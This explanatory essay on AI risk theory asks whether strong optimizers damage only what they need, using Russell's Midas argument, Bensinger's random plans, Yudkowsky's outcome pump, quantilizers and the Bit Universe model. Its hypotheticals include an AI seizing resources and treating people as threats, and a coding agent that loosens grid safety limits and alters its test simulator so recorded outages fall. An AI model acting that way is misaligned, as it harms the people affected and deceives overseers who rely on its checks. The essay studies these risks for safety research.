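# Do strong optimizers disturb only what competes for the resources they need?

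## The claim, the reply and the four ways a feature can be changed

In the theory of artificial intelligence, an optimizer is a system that selects actions because they lead to outcomes that rank high by some goal. A chess program, for example, picks moves because they lead to checkmate. Its goal depends on where the pieces end up, not on the temperature of the room. Most goals likewise depend on only a small part of the world. Writers on AI risk disagree about what happens to the rest as optimizers grow more capable. Some expect strong optimization to overwrite it by default, while others expect an optimizer to disturb only what it can use and what stands in its way.

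Suppose an AI is instructed to build as much computing capacity as possible on a plateau above an inhabited valley. The valley has a river with trout, a village, orchards and a chapel with an old bell. The AI ranks outcomes only by total capacity, so it ranks two futures with the same capacity equally even if one of them has no village. The trout, the orchards and the bell are therefore *unconstrained features*, which are features of the world that the goal does not depend on. If the AI drains the river to cool its machines, the loss of the trout is a *side effect*, which is a change to an unconstrained feature caused by pursuing the goal.

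A feature is "unconstrained" here if the AI's goal doesn't depend on it, even if achieving the goal does. The river may be very important for cooling the machines, but the AI ranks no outcome higher for having a river in it. Much of the disagreement comes from this distinction.

### Optimization power in bits

To say that "strong" optimization is dangerous, one needs some idea of strength. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed a measure in two 2008 essays, *Optimization* and *Measuring Optimization Power*. List all the possible outcomes and rank them by the goal. Count those that rank at least as high as the one the optimizer actually reached, and divide by the total. The result is the chance that a random pick would have done as well. Turning the fraction upside down and taking the logarithm to base 2 gives a figure in bits:

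optimization power = log₂ (all possible outcomes ÷ outcomes at least as good as the one reached)

Suppose the plateau allows 1,048,576 (2²⁰) layouts for the machines. If the AI finds the single best layout, it has hit a target of about one in a million and exerted 20 bits of optimization power. If 1,023 other layouts are at least as good as the one it found, the target includes 1,024 layouts and the figure drops to 10 bits. Each extra bit halves the target. Ordinary engineering already scores very high on this scale. Yudkowsky's example is a Toyota Corolla, which has something like 10²⁹ atoms. Only a vanishing fraction of the possible arrangements of those atoms would make a car.

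The figure depends on which outcomes one counts and how one weights them. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023), which compares several such measures, builds in this dependence by starting from a default distribution, meaning the outcomes one would expect if the optimizer did nothing or took some standard action. The measure also ignores effort. A reader of the original essay objected that exhaustive search, the slowest method, would usually score highest. Yudkowsky himself suggested dividing by the resources used if one wants to measure intelligence. More importantly for the valley, the figure doesn't show where the change occurs. Twenty bits might go entirely into the arrangement of server racks, or they might involve moving a river.

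Alex Flint's *The ground of optimization* (2020) defines optimization by resilience instead of improbability. An optimizing system moves towards a small set of target states from a wide range of starting points, and keeps doing so when something knocks it off course. If someone takes down a wall at night, for example, a building crew puts it back in the morning. A ball rolling to the bottom of a valley also counts, but only weakly, because any barrier stops it. Adding a robot with the goal of getting the ball to the bottom makes the system more resilient, because the robot lifts the ball over the barrier. While Yudkowsky's measure gives the size of the target, Flint's definition shows how optimizers respond to interference, which matters for anything that might get in their way.

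### The overwriting claim

The best-known statement of the first view comes from the computer scientist Stuart Russell. In *Of myths and moonshine*, a short contribution to the website Edge.org, Russell (2014) considered a system that optimizes a function of n variables when its objective depends on only k of them. Such a system "will often set the remaining unconstrained variables to extreme values", and if people care about one of those variables, the solution may be highly undesirable. Russell compared this to the story of King Midas, who got exactly what he asked for. In the valley, n might be 1,000, the number of quantities a surveyor could measure, while k is 1.

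An optimizer can push a variable to an extreme even if its objective does not depend on that variable. In a toy version of the valley, the river carries 100 units of water, the AI diverts W of them, and each diverted unit supports one unit of computing capacity. The flow left in the river is 100 − W. The goal depends only on capacity, which is greatest when W is 100 and the river's flow is zero. The pitch of the chapel bell appears in neither the goal nor the equation for capacity, so every pitch is equally good. Maximizing capacity therefore gives no reason for the pitch to go to an extreme or to stay as it is.

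Russell's sentence is broad enough to cover both the river and the bell, and most of the argument depends on the difference between them. The river runs dry because the AI has a use for water, as the competition reply would predict. The overwriting claim adds something to that reply only if it also applies to the bell.

Rob Bensinger of MIRI made a related claim in *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin* (2023). Bensinger argues that any sequence of actions that pushes the world into a sufficiently hard-to-reach state is likely to be dangerous, whatever kind of system produced it. Bensinger supports this with a thought experiment about drawing a successful plan at random, where harmless plans exist but are a small minority. Yet the reasons Bensinger gives for the danger are largely about competition, because ambitious plans are likelier to succeed if they include gathering resources and eliminating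 threats. One can therefore share the overwriting view's bleak forecast but explain it by competition, the mechanism in the rival view. The two explanations lead to different predictions about features that an optimizer has no use for, and about optimizers that need very little.

### The competition reply

Nate Soares, also of MIRI, discusses the intuition behind the reply in *But why would the AI kill us?* (2023). The intuition is that an AI indifferent to people might let them live because it has no particular reason to go out of its way to kill them. Soares disagrees, but the intuition is plausible, because an AI that gives no weight to the trout gains nothing from either their survival or their death.

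A careful defender would reply that changing things takes effort, and that an optimizer makes the effort only where doing so raises its score. An unconstrained feature will therefore stay roughly as it was unless it uses or contains resources that the optimizer needs, or obstructs the goal. The damage could still be large, since an optimizer with a use for everything on a continent may well strip the continent. But on this view the optimizer's needs limit what it damages. The AI on the plateau will drain the river if it needs the water, and leave the bell alone if it has no use for bronze.

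Alex Turner proposed a related view in *The Catastrophic Convergence Conjecture*. He conjectured that badly aimed goals tend to lead to catastrophe because they give an optimizer an incentive to seek power, roughly the ability to achieve many different goals. Turner noted exceptions. A goal of harming people for its own sake leads to catastrophe directly, and a goal best served by doing nothing doesn't lead to catastrophe. The competition reply can account for both cases. A goal of harming people depends on what happens to them, so they are not unconstrained features, and an optimizer that does nothing has no side effects to explain.

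### Four routes to a side effect

The most obvious way for the AI to change the valley is *consumption*, which means using up or occupying features that are useful to it. The AI takes the river for cooling and the orchards for building land.

An optimizer may also change a feature because it is an *obstacle*. The villagers might switch off the power or win a court order to halt construction, and an optimizer that foresees this has a reason to deal with them even if it needs nothing they own. It can deal with an obstacle without destroying it. Flint's robot leaves the barrier standing and carries the ball over it, and the AI might find it easier to pay the villagers off than to fight them.

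The third route is the *by-product*. Suppose the AI leaves the river in its bed but returns the cooling water ten degrees warmer, and the heat kills the trout downstream. The AI has no use for the trout, and they are not in its way. Their deaths are a side effect of the cooling.

The last route is *arbitrary choice* among plans that the goal ranks equally. Suppose the cooling tanks need a fixed volume of water each day, and can fill either in a single hour at night or slowly around the clock, at the same cost. Filling them in an hour leaves the riverbed dry for that hour and kills the trout, while filling them slowly does the trout no harm. The goal favours neither schedule, so whether the trout survive depends on whatever breaks the tie.

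Defenders of the competition reply accept consumption and obstruction, the two exceptions it includes. The disagreement is about by-products and arbitrary choice.

Physics gives the overwriting side some support on by-products. *Measuring Optimization Power* describes a switch whose position nobody knows. Forcing it into the desired position removes one bit of entropy, or disorder, from the switch, and by the second law of thermodynamics that entropy has to go somewhere else. Optimizing in general means putting order into the variables one cares about and disorder into the others, so some by-product is unavoidable. But Yudkowsky's example is a single photon of waste heat radiated into empty space, which is about as harmless as a by-product can be, so the argument shows that by-products exist but not how large they are.

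On arbitrary choice, a defender of the reply can say that exact ties are rare and that doing nothing usually takes the fewest resources. That works for the bell but less well for the water schedule, because an AI that needs the water must fill its tanks at some hour and so can't leave things as they were. In the later essay *No instrumental convergence without AI psychology* (2026), written partly in answer to Bensinger, Turner argues that the world determines which plans exist and how much success an optimizer gives up by choosing a safe one, but that the plan it picks also depends on how it generates and selects plans. In a tie, an optimizer gives up no success by choosing the safe plan. A system with even a faint habit of leaving things as it found them would therefore spare the trout every time, while a system that picks at random would kill them about half the time.

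### What counts as a resource

Whether the competition reply holds depends on how broadly "resource" is defined. In the narrow sense, a resource is an input that the optimizer uses up or occupies. The LessWrong wiki article *Instrumental convergence* quotes a 2008 list by the AI researcher Steve Omohundro that includes space, time, matter and free energy (energy available to do work). Computing time is also a resource in this sense.

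In the broad sense, a resource is anything that limits what the optimizer can do. It is easy to switch from one sense to the other without noticing. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) observes that resources, information and cognitive enhancement all increase an agent's power to achieve its goals, and once these are grouped together, it is not obvious what to exclude. The river's capacity to carry off heat and the villagers' patience both limit the AI on the plateau, so both are resources in the broad sense.

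In the narrow sense, the AI did not compete with the trout that died in warm water, since it returned the water, so the reply is false. In the broad sense, the trout and the AI can be said to have competed for the river's capacity to absorb heat, so the reply holds. But if every dead trout counts as proof of competition, no side effect could ever count against the reply, and it is true by definition.

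The broad sense does have some content, though, because capacity to absorb waste can run out, and an optimizer that expects to run short of it has a reason to ration it. But the limit may not constrain the optimizer itself. Suppose the trout die at the present level of heat, but the river could take ten times the heat that the AI will ever produce before the machines suffered. Then the AI is not short of anything, and calling the deaths competition only relabels a by-product. The narrow sense avoids this problem by making the reply a falsifiable claim that no unconstrained feature changes unless the optimizer consumes it, occupies it or needs it out of the way.

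Even the narrow list of resources covers the chapel bell, which, like every physical object, contains matter and takes up space. Whether an optimizer would ever need that matter or space depends on how much it can use.

### Bounded and unbounded goals

A goal is *bounded* if an optimizer can fully meet it with limited resources, after which more resources add little or nothing, and unbounded if more resources always help. According to *Instrumental convergence*, an optimizer will use every joule of energy it can reach if, for any plan, there is another plan that uses one more joule and scores higher.

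*Dangerous optimisation includes variance minimisation*, a forum essay that disputes Russell's sentence, illustrates the effect of bounding a goal. An AI can make widgets by conventional production (10 widgets), efficient production (15), new methods (30), dominating the world's widget industry (10,000) or taking over the world (10⁶⁰). If its goal is to make as many widgets as possible, its best option is to take over the world. If its goal is to make 15 widgets, efficient production is enough, and the AI appears to have no reason to push anything else to an extreme.

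The essay then complicates its own example. Give the AI a score of −(v − 15)², where v is the number of widgets, so that the best possible score is zero. In a world with accidents v varies, and the expected score works out as

−(variance of v) − (average of v − 15)².

Getting the average right fixes only the second term. A factory that averages exactly 15 widgets with a variance of 4 scores −4. Spare machines and control over its suppliers might reduce the variance to 0.01 and raise the score to −0.01. The gains from further control shrink quickly but do not reach zero while any uncertainty remains, so a goal that looks bounded can keep rewarding control over the surroundings.

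*Instrumental convergence* describes a type of agent that should take only the minimum it needs. Its goal penalizes its impact on the world, and its aims are all confined to a limited region of space and time and take limited effort. Few possible goals have both properties, according to the article, so designers would have to build them in deliberately. An instruction to build as much computing capacity as possible, for example, has neither.

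## Does a narrow target leave the rest of the world to chance?

A target can be very narrow even when hitting it takes few resources, as when only one layout of the server racks on the plateau works. Bensinger, in his thought experiment about random plans, nevertheless treats a goal's difficulty as dangerous in itself. If he is right, narrow targets endanger the chapel bell as well as the river.

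### Drawing a successful plan at random

Bensinger imagines drawing a plan at random from all those that could be written in an existing formal language, with short plans likelier than long ones. A plan is a sequence of actions, including thoughts and written text. All we know about the drawn plan is that carrying it out would achieve some superhumanly ambitious technological goal, such as a fast-running computer emulation of a whole human brain. Bensinger concludes that pressing a button to carry out the plan would very probably kill everyone.

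Three premises lead from the draw to the deaths. The first is that the goal is so hard that a successful plan usually involves acquiring enough knowledge and technology to do many other dangerous things. The second, which introduces competition, is that gathering resources and eliminating threats makes success more likely. The third is that people are both resources and threats, because an AI could use their bodies, food, water, air and sunlight, and because they could build a rival AI with a different plan.

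Chance plays a part only in drawing the plan at random, which ensures that nobody has picked it for being harmless. The premise about knowledge and technology shows only that the plan could do great harm. The reason to expect harm is competition for resources. Without that competition, the danger would depend on how common disaster is among successful plans, and the argument would give no reason to think it common.

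To connect random plans to real AI, Bensinger claims that current methods are on course to produce systems that resemble randomly drawn successful plans more than they resemble the plans of a civilization of brilliant humans, though neither comparison is a good approximation. In his view, human plans seem safe because they are weak or because they come from human brains, which contain a lot of machinery that AI systems lack.

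The AI researcher Quintin Pope disputed this step, objecting that training a neural network is nothing like picking at random from all the networks that make few errors. Engineers train a network by stochastic gradient descent, which adjusts the network's internal numbers in many small steps to reduce its errors on training data. Pope also argued that if human plans don't look like random plans, as Bensinger's own contrast suggests, that is evidence against the idea that layered search processes tend to produce random-looking plans.

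A defender answered that training is still a random draw, only with different odds. Pope replied that this could be said of any training process, so the conclusion needs a stronger claim about which plans training favours and how they differ from the ones human learning favours. The defender then suggested arguing instead that human plans have unusual properties, arising from human biology and culture, that large neural networks will lack. Another critic disagreed, arguing that language models learn from human writing and end up with internal representations similar to those of humans. The dispute was now about how human-like trained systems are, which calculations with random plans cannot settle.

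Another commenter accepted that the plan is drawn at random but doubted that lethal plans would dominate the successful ones. If the draw favours short plans, a complete plan for taking over the world might well be at a disadvantage, because it could be longer than one that just does the task. The commenter suspected that the argument assumes an AI that maximizes its chance of success. An AI that took the first plan that seemed good enough might pick a harmless one, depending on how it searches.

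Whether the draw favors a plan that seizes resources depends on how much precision the seizure requires and how much it saves later. Suppose each extra binary digit halves a plan's weight in the draw. A careful plan works only if 1,000 of its digits are exactly right, and any other digits can take either value. Each free digit doubles the number of working variants but halves the weight of each, so their combined weight is 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰ however many free digits there are. Another plan starts by seizing resources, which takes 300 exact digits. The extra resources leave room for waste and mistakes, so the rest of the plan takes only 400. This plan outweighs the careful one by 2³⁰⁰ to 1. If the seizure takes 700 digits instead, the careful plan outweighs it by 2¹⁰⁰ to 1.

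So lethal plans dominate only if seizing resources lets a plan leave out more detail than the seizure itself requires. That is plausible for very hard goals, but Bensinger's premises don't establish either amount.

### The outcome pump

To test the effect of a narrow target alone, we need an optimizer that consumes nothing and makes no plans. Yudkowsky's *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* (2007) describes an imaginary one, the outcome pump. It contains a tiny time machine that resets time unless a chosen outcome occurs, so it only filters what might have happened anyway. If you connect it to a coin and choose heads, the coin will come up heads. You can also set the pump to make an outcome more likely without guaranteeing it. If it resets after 99% of heads and 1% of tails, the odds shift from even to 99 to 1 in favour of tails.

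In Yudkowsky's story, a fire traps the user's mother inside a building. The user shows the pump a photograph of her and makes a reset less likely the further she gets from the building's centre. The gas main explodes and hurls her body into the air. The pump almost always resets futures in which someone presses its regret button, but a burning beam falls on the user as they reach for it. If the user had ruled out explosions, the mother would have fallen from an upper window and broken her neck.

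Yudkowsky concludes that no wish is safe unless it includes all of the wisher's values. In a note added in 2024, he stresses that the essay is about how complex those values are, not whether an AI could understand them.

The pump doesn't need the building or the gas, so competition for resources can't explain the damage. But the damage isn't random either. The explosion happens because it moves the mother a long way, and the beam falls because the user was about to press the button. Events that affect neither, such as a church bell ringing in the next town, are as likely as they were before.

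One reader objected that rescues are much more common than explosions, and compared a wish for the mother to be 100 metres away in 20 minutes with a wish for her to be that far away in five seconds. Suppose, for illustration, that firefighters would carry her to safety within 20 minutes in one case in ten, and an explosion would throw her clear in one case in a million. The pump would then almost always grant the first wish through a rescue, and through an explosion only about once in 100,000 times. Five seconds is too short for a rescue, so an explosion becomes a likely way to grant the second wish. In the reader's view, only wishes that were very unlikely to come true anyway are unsafe.

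Others answered that the pump can use any event that physics allows, including ones a person would consider abnormal. If everything depends on tiny random events among atoms, the most likely way to grant a wish might be a chain reaction from a small hot spot, a change in a firefighter's brain or a fault in the pump's sensors. Probability also limits the pump in the story, where the time machine breaks down if the wish is too unlikely. On either view, the damage depends on how likely each outcome was before the pump acted.

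### How far success can raise the odds of a side effect

Call the wish G and some side effect S. Before anyone switches on the pump, G has probability 2⁻ⁿ, so granting it takes n bits of optimization power, and S has probability p. The pump removes every future without G, which leaves

P(S given G) = P(S and G) ÷ P(G).

Futures with both S and G can't be more common than futures with S, so the first term on the right is at most p. Dividing by 2⁻ⁿ is the same as multiplying by 2ⁿ, and therefore

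P(S given G) ≤ p × 2ⁿ.

Suppose a side effect has a base probability of one in a billion. If n is 10, then 2ⁿ is 1,024, and the side effect's probability after optimization is at most about one in a million. If n is 30, then 2ⁿ is about 1.07 billion and the bound is about 1.07, which excludes nothing because no probability can exceed 1. Strong optimization might therefore make very rare accidents common, although weak optimization can't.

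Whether it does depends on how the side effect is connected to success. The exact probability is

P(S given G) = p × P(G given S) ÷ P(G).

The ratio P(G given S) ÷ P(G) measures how much likelier success becomes when the side effect occurs. If the side effect guarantees success, the ratio is 2ⁿ and the side effect's probability reaches the bound. If the side effect makes success less likely, the ratio is below 1 and optimization makes the side effect rarer.

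If the two are independent, the ratio is exactly 1 and the probability stays at p, whether n is 10, 30 or 1,000. So we can't predict from narrowness alone what happens to unconstrained features. With enough of them, some will change. For example, among a million independent features that each have a one-in-a-million chance of changing, at least one changes about 63% of the time, with or without optimization.

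Still, a plan's success can be correlated with a side effect even when the goal and the thing harmed don't compete for resources. Suppose one plan in a million for the plateau moves a lot of earth, and the rest do almost nothing, so they never achieve the goal or harm anything. Half of the big plans muddy the river and kill the trout. One big plan in a thousand achieves the goal, regardless of whether it kills the trout. The trout then die in one in two million of all plans, but in half of the successful ones.

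The trout in this example die because a hard goal selects for plans that do a lot, and such plans have more by-products. The trout are neither useful to the plan nor in its way. This partly supports the overwriting claim, but the danger comes from the scale of the activity, not the number of bits. If only one big plan in a billion achieved the goal, the target would be far narrower, but the trout would still die half the time.

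### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor, a researcher at MIRI, proposed an AI design based on the same kind of bound, which MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarizes. A *quantilizer* starts from a base distribution over possible actions, such as the probability that a human would take each one. It ranks the actions by how well they serve its goal, then picks at random from the top fraction q instead of taking the best one. A 0.1-quantilizer picks from the top tenth. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, proves that no action becomes more than 1/q times as likely as it was in the base distribution. The fraction q corresponds to 2⁻ⁿ, so a 0.1-quantilizer exerts a little over three bits of optimization.

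It follows that if the side effects of a human's actions cost £1 on average, those of a 0.1-quantilizer's actions cost at most £10 on average, and those of a 0.01-quantilizer's at most £100. Taylor also showed that quantilizing is the best strategy that limits costs in this way.

The guarantee weakens if things the goal leaves out can bring gains as well as losses. Suppose half of a human's actions bring a hidden gain of £1,000 and the other half a hidden loss of £1,000. The average hidden loss is zero, and so is twice that average. But if the harmful actions rank higher by the goal, a 0.5-quantilizer takes only those and loses £1,000 every time. Carey proves that with no upper limit on the hidden gains, a quantilizer has no guarantee. This problem doesn't affect the p × 2ⁿ bound, because the probabilities of side effects can't be negative and so can't offset one another.

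Repeated choices are harder to deal with. Taylor found that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games, probably because the increases in risk multiply. If a 0.1-quantilizer makes nine separate choices, each can be ten times likelier than it would be for a human, so a particular sequence can be a billion times likelier. A one-in-a-billion disaster could then become likely even though each choice is only mildly optimized.

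Carey tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks, using recordings of human play as the base distribution. In one, the AI controlled a hopping robot whose stated goal was to lean forward, while the real aim was to keep moving forward for as long as possible. An ordinary optimizer leaned forward and fell over. Quantilizers beat the optimizers at the real aim in all three tasks. They clearly beat plain imitation of humans only in the hopping task, with q at 0.01, and did somewhat worse than imitation in the other two.

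The forum essay *Quantilizers and Generative Models* considers building a quantilizer by asking a language model many times how a good person would accomplish a task and keeping the best answer. Keeping the best of N answers gives roughly log₂ N bits of optimization, so ten bits take about 1,000 answers and 30 bits about a billion. The method is only as safe as the answers it starts from. Choosing from more answers may turn up ones the model very rarely gives, such as one in which it plays a deceptive AI posing as a brilliant biologist. In the newsletter of Forethought, a research organization, a proponent of risk-averse AI called training a quantilizer an open problem.

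### Competent pursuit of an arbitrary goal

A quantilizer stays fairly close to ordinary behaviour. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, ask what happens without that restraint, when an AI knows the world well but its goal only approximates what its designer wants.

Marklund and colleagues compare two forms of ignorance. An *uninformed policy* is a way of acting that reflects no knowledge of the world or of the designer's wishes. For example, a humanoid robot controlled by an untrained neural network falls over and lies there, which is useless but harmless. An *uninformed reward* is a goal that reflects no such knowledge, pursued by an AI that does know the world. If an untrained network assigns scores to camera images and a superintelligent robot maximizes the score, the robot may rearrange the world into something unrecognizable. They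 call a result catastrophic if it falls below a safety threshold somewhere between these two outcomes.

Their more practical example is a coding agent that maintains the software for an energy grid. Random actions would do little harm, since the agent needs some skill even to get a code change accepted. A very capable agent with the goal of reducing outages might loosen the safety limits that trigger protective shutdowns and alter the simulator that tests its code. Recorded outages would fall, but the risk of a catastrophic blackout would rise.

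Marklund and colleagues illustrate the mechanism with a toy case in which each outcome has a 1% probability of being safe, but each policy has a 99% probability of leading to a safe outcome. An AI that picks a policy at random is safe 99% of the time, while an AI that picks the best attainable outcome according to a goal unrelated to safety is safe 1% of the time. The toy case doesn't explain this gap, because it assumes that most policies lead to safe outcomes even though most attainable outcomes are unsafe.

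To make an AI's goal safe, the designer must do more than point out one safe outcome, because that outcome may turn out to be unattainable. Suppose the outcomes fall at random into 1,000 lists, and the AI can attain only the outcomes on one list. The designer doesn't know which list, so the goal needs a good chance of ranking a safe outcome first on each of them. If the AI has to be safe at least half the time, this takes about 2.3 bits of information per list, or about 2,300 bits in total.

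Theorem 1 in the paper extends this to a broader class of cases. In simplified notation,

bits needed ≥ (1 ÷ a) × D(v, b).

Here a is the average chance that a capable AI could bring about a given outcome, for whichever outcome is easiest to attain. The safety threshold is v, on a scale where the best possible result is 1. The baseline b is the average result of pursuing the best uninformed reward, plus half a standard deviation. D is a standard measure of how far apart two probabilities are:

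D(v, b) = v log₂(v ÷ b) + (1 − v) log₂((1 − v) ÷ (1 − b)).

If v is 0.5 and b is 0.001, D is about 4. If a is also one in a billion, the designer must supply about 4 billion bits, or half a gigabyte, of information about what the designer wants.

Marklund and colleagues expect much larger numbers in practice. For the coding agent, an outcome is a record of everything it will observe, which might take terabytes to specify, and the designer might need millions or billions of such records. But D depends on how rare safe outcomes are, not on how long each one takes to describe. With v at 0.5, D reaches a terabyte only if b is about 1 in 2^(16 trillion).

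They also prove that a little optimization can help, a result they call Goldilocks' Law. In this version the AI weighs its goal against staying close to the best uninformed policies, and a number λ sets how much the goal counts. If those policies sometimes differ in how good they really are, then however few bits the designer can supply, there is some goal and some positive value of λ with which the AI will do better than those policies on average. The proof uses a goal made up of a faint signal of the designer's wishes buried in noise. The guaranteed improvement could be tiny.

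This restrained AI is close to being a quantilizer. It multiplies the probability of each policy by e to the power of λ times the policy's expected score, then rescales the probabilities so that they add up to 1. If the scores differ by at most 1, no policy's probability grows by more than a factor of e^λ. Setting λ to 7 allows a factor of about 1,100, close to the 1,024 that ten bits allow.

### Where the theorem's assumptions matter

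Theorem 1 assumes that the values of outcomes are independent of one another, so an AI that learns its designer objects to 1,000 dead trout can infer nothing about 1,001. Marklund and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and prove a second theorem that groups outcomes into classes. The AI generalizes perfectly within a class and not at all between classes, and *a* becomes the chance of reaching a whole class. They argue that *a* could stay tiny, because similar outcomes are likely to be either all attainable or all unattainable.

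That is doubtful for at least one class, the set of all futures in which the valley stays roughly as it is. A capable AI could almost always reach that class by doing very little, so a would be close to 1. In the example above, the minimum would fall from 4 billion bits to about 4. An AI that kept to this class might not accomplish much, but the theorem would no longer show that making it safe takes a prohibitive amount of information.

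The rule for breaking ties matters even more for unconstrained features. When several outcomes score equally well, the AI in the model takes the one with the lowest number on a fixed list. The numbering doesn't depend on the current state of the world. In the toy case, an AI whose goal ranks all outcomes equally takes the lowest-numbered attainable outcome, which is safe 1% of the time and a disaster the other 99%.

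If the same AI instead breaks ties by following a fixed default policy, it is safe 99% of the time, even though its designer has supplied no information. The theorem doesn't cover this AI, because the proof depends on the numbered list. Real systems may be more like this AI. Marklund and colleagues mention that developers often keep a language model close to its pretrained version during later training, which favours familiar behaviour in a tie, though familiar behaviour can still be harmful.

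The uninformed reward is also a poor match for the AI on the plateau, whose goal of total computing capacity does not depend on the colour of the orchards or the angle of the bell. An untrained network that scores camera images can respond to every pixel, so its goal may depend on both. If it does, they are not unconstrained features, and a robot that changes them to raise its score is pursuing its goal directly.

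The model is therefore better suited to goals that depend on almost everything in slightly wrong ways. Goals learned from human feedback may be like that, because a network trained on people's choices can pick up incidental details of the examples. If a goal ignores most of the world, the theorem doesn't establish whether the optimizer would change the ignored features. That depends on whether changing a feature helps to achieve the goal, as it does in models where the feature and the goal draw on the same limited resources.

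## Formal models: which features a maximizer strips and which it leaves

A *maximizer* is an optimizer that always carries out a plan with the highest score it can reach. Two mathematical models describe what a maximizer does to the parts of the world that its goal ignores. In one, those parts hold resources that the maximizer can take and use elsewhere. In the other, everything in the world draws on a single budget.

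### Regions, resources and cheap lunches

*Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Benson-Tilsen and Soares, 2016) models the universe as a set of separate regions, each in one of finitely many states. At every time step, the agent takes one action in each region. It divides its resources among the regions, and the actions it can take in a region depend on the resources it assigns there. Actions can consume or produce resources. Resources include energy and matter, as well as technology the agent needs to convert some resources into others. Halting takes no resources, so the agent always has at least one available action.

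The agent scores each region by its final state and tries to maximize the total. It is *indifferent* to a region if it gives every possible state of that region the same score, which makes everything in the region an unconstrained feature. If the plateau and the valley are separate regions, an AI that ranks outcomes only by computing capacity on the plateau is indifferent to the valley.

Benson-Tilsen and Soares call an action in a region a *null action* if it brings the agent no new resources. A *cheap lunch* is a series of actions in one region in which each action returns at least the resources it took and at least one produces something new. Their example is making solar panels, which takes a lot of energy at first and later returns it. To fit the definition exactly, building a panel and running it until it has returned that energy would have to count as a single action. A cheap lunch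 that needs no resources to get started is a *free lunch*.

Theorem 1 covers the case where an ignored region offers a cheap lunch and the agent's best plan for the other regions leaves enough spare resources to start it. In that case, at least one optimal plan takes resources from the ignored region. Benson-Tilsen and Soares prove this by adding the cheap lunch to the best plan. The score stays the same because the addition uses only spare resources and the agent doesn't care what happens to the region. The original plan, which leaves the region alone, is therefore also optimal, and the model doesn't specify which optimal plan the agent picks.

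Under the conditions of Theorem 2, the agent no longer has that choice. If the cheap lunch would make possible a plan that scores even slightly higher than the best the agent can do without resources from the ignored region, then every optimal plan takes resources from that region.

Theorem 3 covers an AI that cares a little about the state of the valley. Suppose the valley's best and worst possible states differ by 5 points in the AI's scoring. If resources from the valley would add more than 5 points on the plateau, every optimal plan still involves taking them.

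An AI can take resources without doing damage. If it put solar panels on bare rock above the village, it would be taking resources from the valley but might not affect the trout. Conversely, a null action can wreck a region without producing anything. The theorems therefore predict damage only where extracting the resources does harm, as draining the river would.

The model also has no by-products. Regions affect one another only through the agent's stock of resources, so warm water from the plateau can't reach the trout. Benson-Tilsen and Soares separated the regions to isolate the case of an agent that has a use for a place but doesn't care about it, and they acknowledge that real physics has no such boundaries. The model therefore tests consumption and, to some extent, arbitrary choice, but not by-products, where the competition reply looks weakest.

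### The Bit Universe

Benson-Tilsen and Soares illustrate the theorems with a toy world called the Bit Universe. Each region is a row of bits, and each bit is 0, 1 or X, where X stands for disorder. If the agent burns a 0 or a 1, it gains one unit of energy and the bit permanently becomes an X. It can spend a unit of energy to turn a 0 into a 1 or a 1 into a 0. Its goal is to have as many 1s as possible in the regions it cares about.

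Suppose the ignored region has three bits left to burn, and the other regions contain four 0s and are otherwise disordered. Burning all three ignored bits gives the agent enough energy to set three of the 0s to 1, for a score of 3. If it spares the ignored region, it has to use those 0s as fuel, and the best it can do is burn two and set the other two, for a score of 2. So every optimal plan burns bits in the ignored region.

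The agent can also score 3 without burning every ignored bit, by burning two of them and one of its own 0s and then setting the three 0s that remain. Benson-Tilsen and Soares prove more generally that if the other regions start with at least as many 0s as there are bits in a region, every optimal plan burns all of the ignored region's bits or all but one.

When the agent has less to do, it burns less. With only two 0s to set, it needs two units of energy, so it burns two ignored bits, scores 2 and has no use for the third. The same arithmetic gives the other cases, still with three bits in the ignored region:

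| 0s to set elsewhere | Best score if the agent spares the ignored region | Best score overall | Fewest ignored bits an optimal plan can burn |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| 4 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| 5 | 2 | 4 | 3 |

With up to three 0s, the damage exactly matches the agent's needs, which fits the competition reply. With more than three, the agent needs more than the region holds, and at most one bit can survive. But the last column gives only the minimum damage. When the agent has nothing to set, a plan that burns all three ignored bits scores 0, the same as a plan that burns none.

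These results also depend on how much energy it takes to burn the ignored bits. If each one lay behind a fence that took a unit of energy to cross, burning it would yield no more energy than the agent used to reach it. The agent could then never beat the scores in the second column, and every row would have an optimal plan that spared the region completely.

Caring about a region doesn't necessarily keep it intact either. If the agent gives some weight to 1s in a region, an optimal plan leaves at most one 0 there and sets or burns the rest. Inhabitants who liked their 0s would lose nearly all of them. Even a 1 that the agent values may be burned. If a 1 in one region is worth 1 point, and its energy could set a 0 in a second region where a 1 is worth 3 points, the agent will burn the 1. But if there is also a 0 in a third region where a 1 would be worth 2 points, the agent does better to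 burn that 0 and keep the 1, even though the 1 is in the region it values least. It then gets 4 points instead of 3.

### Resources elsewhere

The physicist Frank Tipler (2015), in *AI's Will Save Us All*, argued that AIs would have no reason for violence against people. Humans live in a thin layer of oxygen around one small planet, while AIs could spread through the whole universe. Tipler expected them to leave Earth permanently, much as nearly all of humanity left the East African Rift Valley where it began. He assumed that they would meet their needs elsewhere, not that they would need very little, since he thought they might take the Moon or Mars apart.

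Benson-Tilsen and Soares answer that, even if other places are richer, an AI that can have both the asteroid belt and Earth gives up Earth only if stripping it uses more resources than it yields. They find this implausible. A square metre of land receives about 10⁷ joules of sunlight a day, and the living matter on an average square metre stores about 10⁸ joules of chemical energy, or ten days' worth of sunlight. Humans have already extracted a surplus from the biosphere with much cruder tools.

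The Bit Universe shows what Tipler's argument would need. If we add a distant region with ten more bits that the agent doesn't care about, an agent with four 0s to set can get all its energy there, so an optimal plan can now spare the three bits nearby. But plans that burn the nearby bits score just as well, and if reaching the distant bits uses any resources, the nearby ones are the better source. With a hundred 0s to set, the ten extra bits make little difference and the agent burns the nearby ones too. Abundance elsewhere protects a region only if the agent's needs have a limit, and even then it helps if the region is harder to get resources from.

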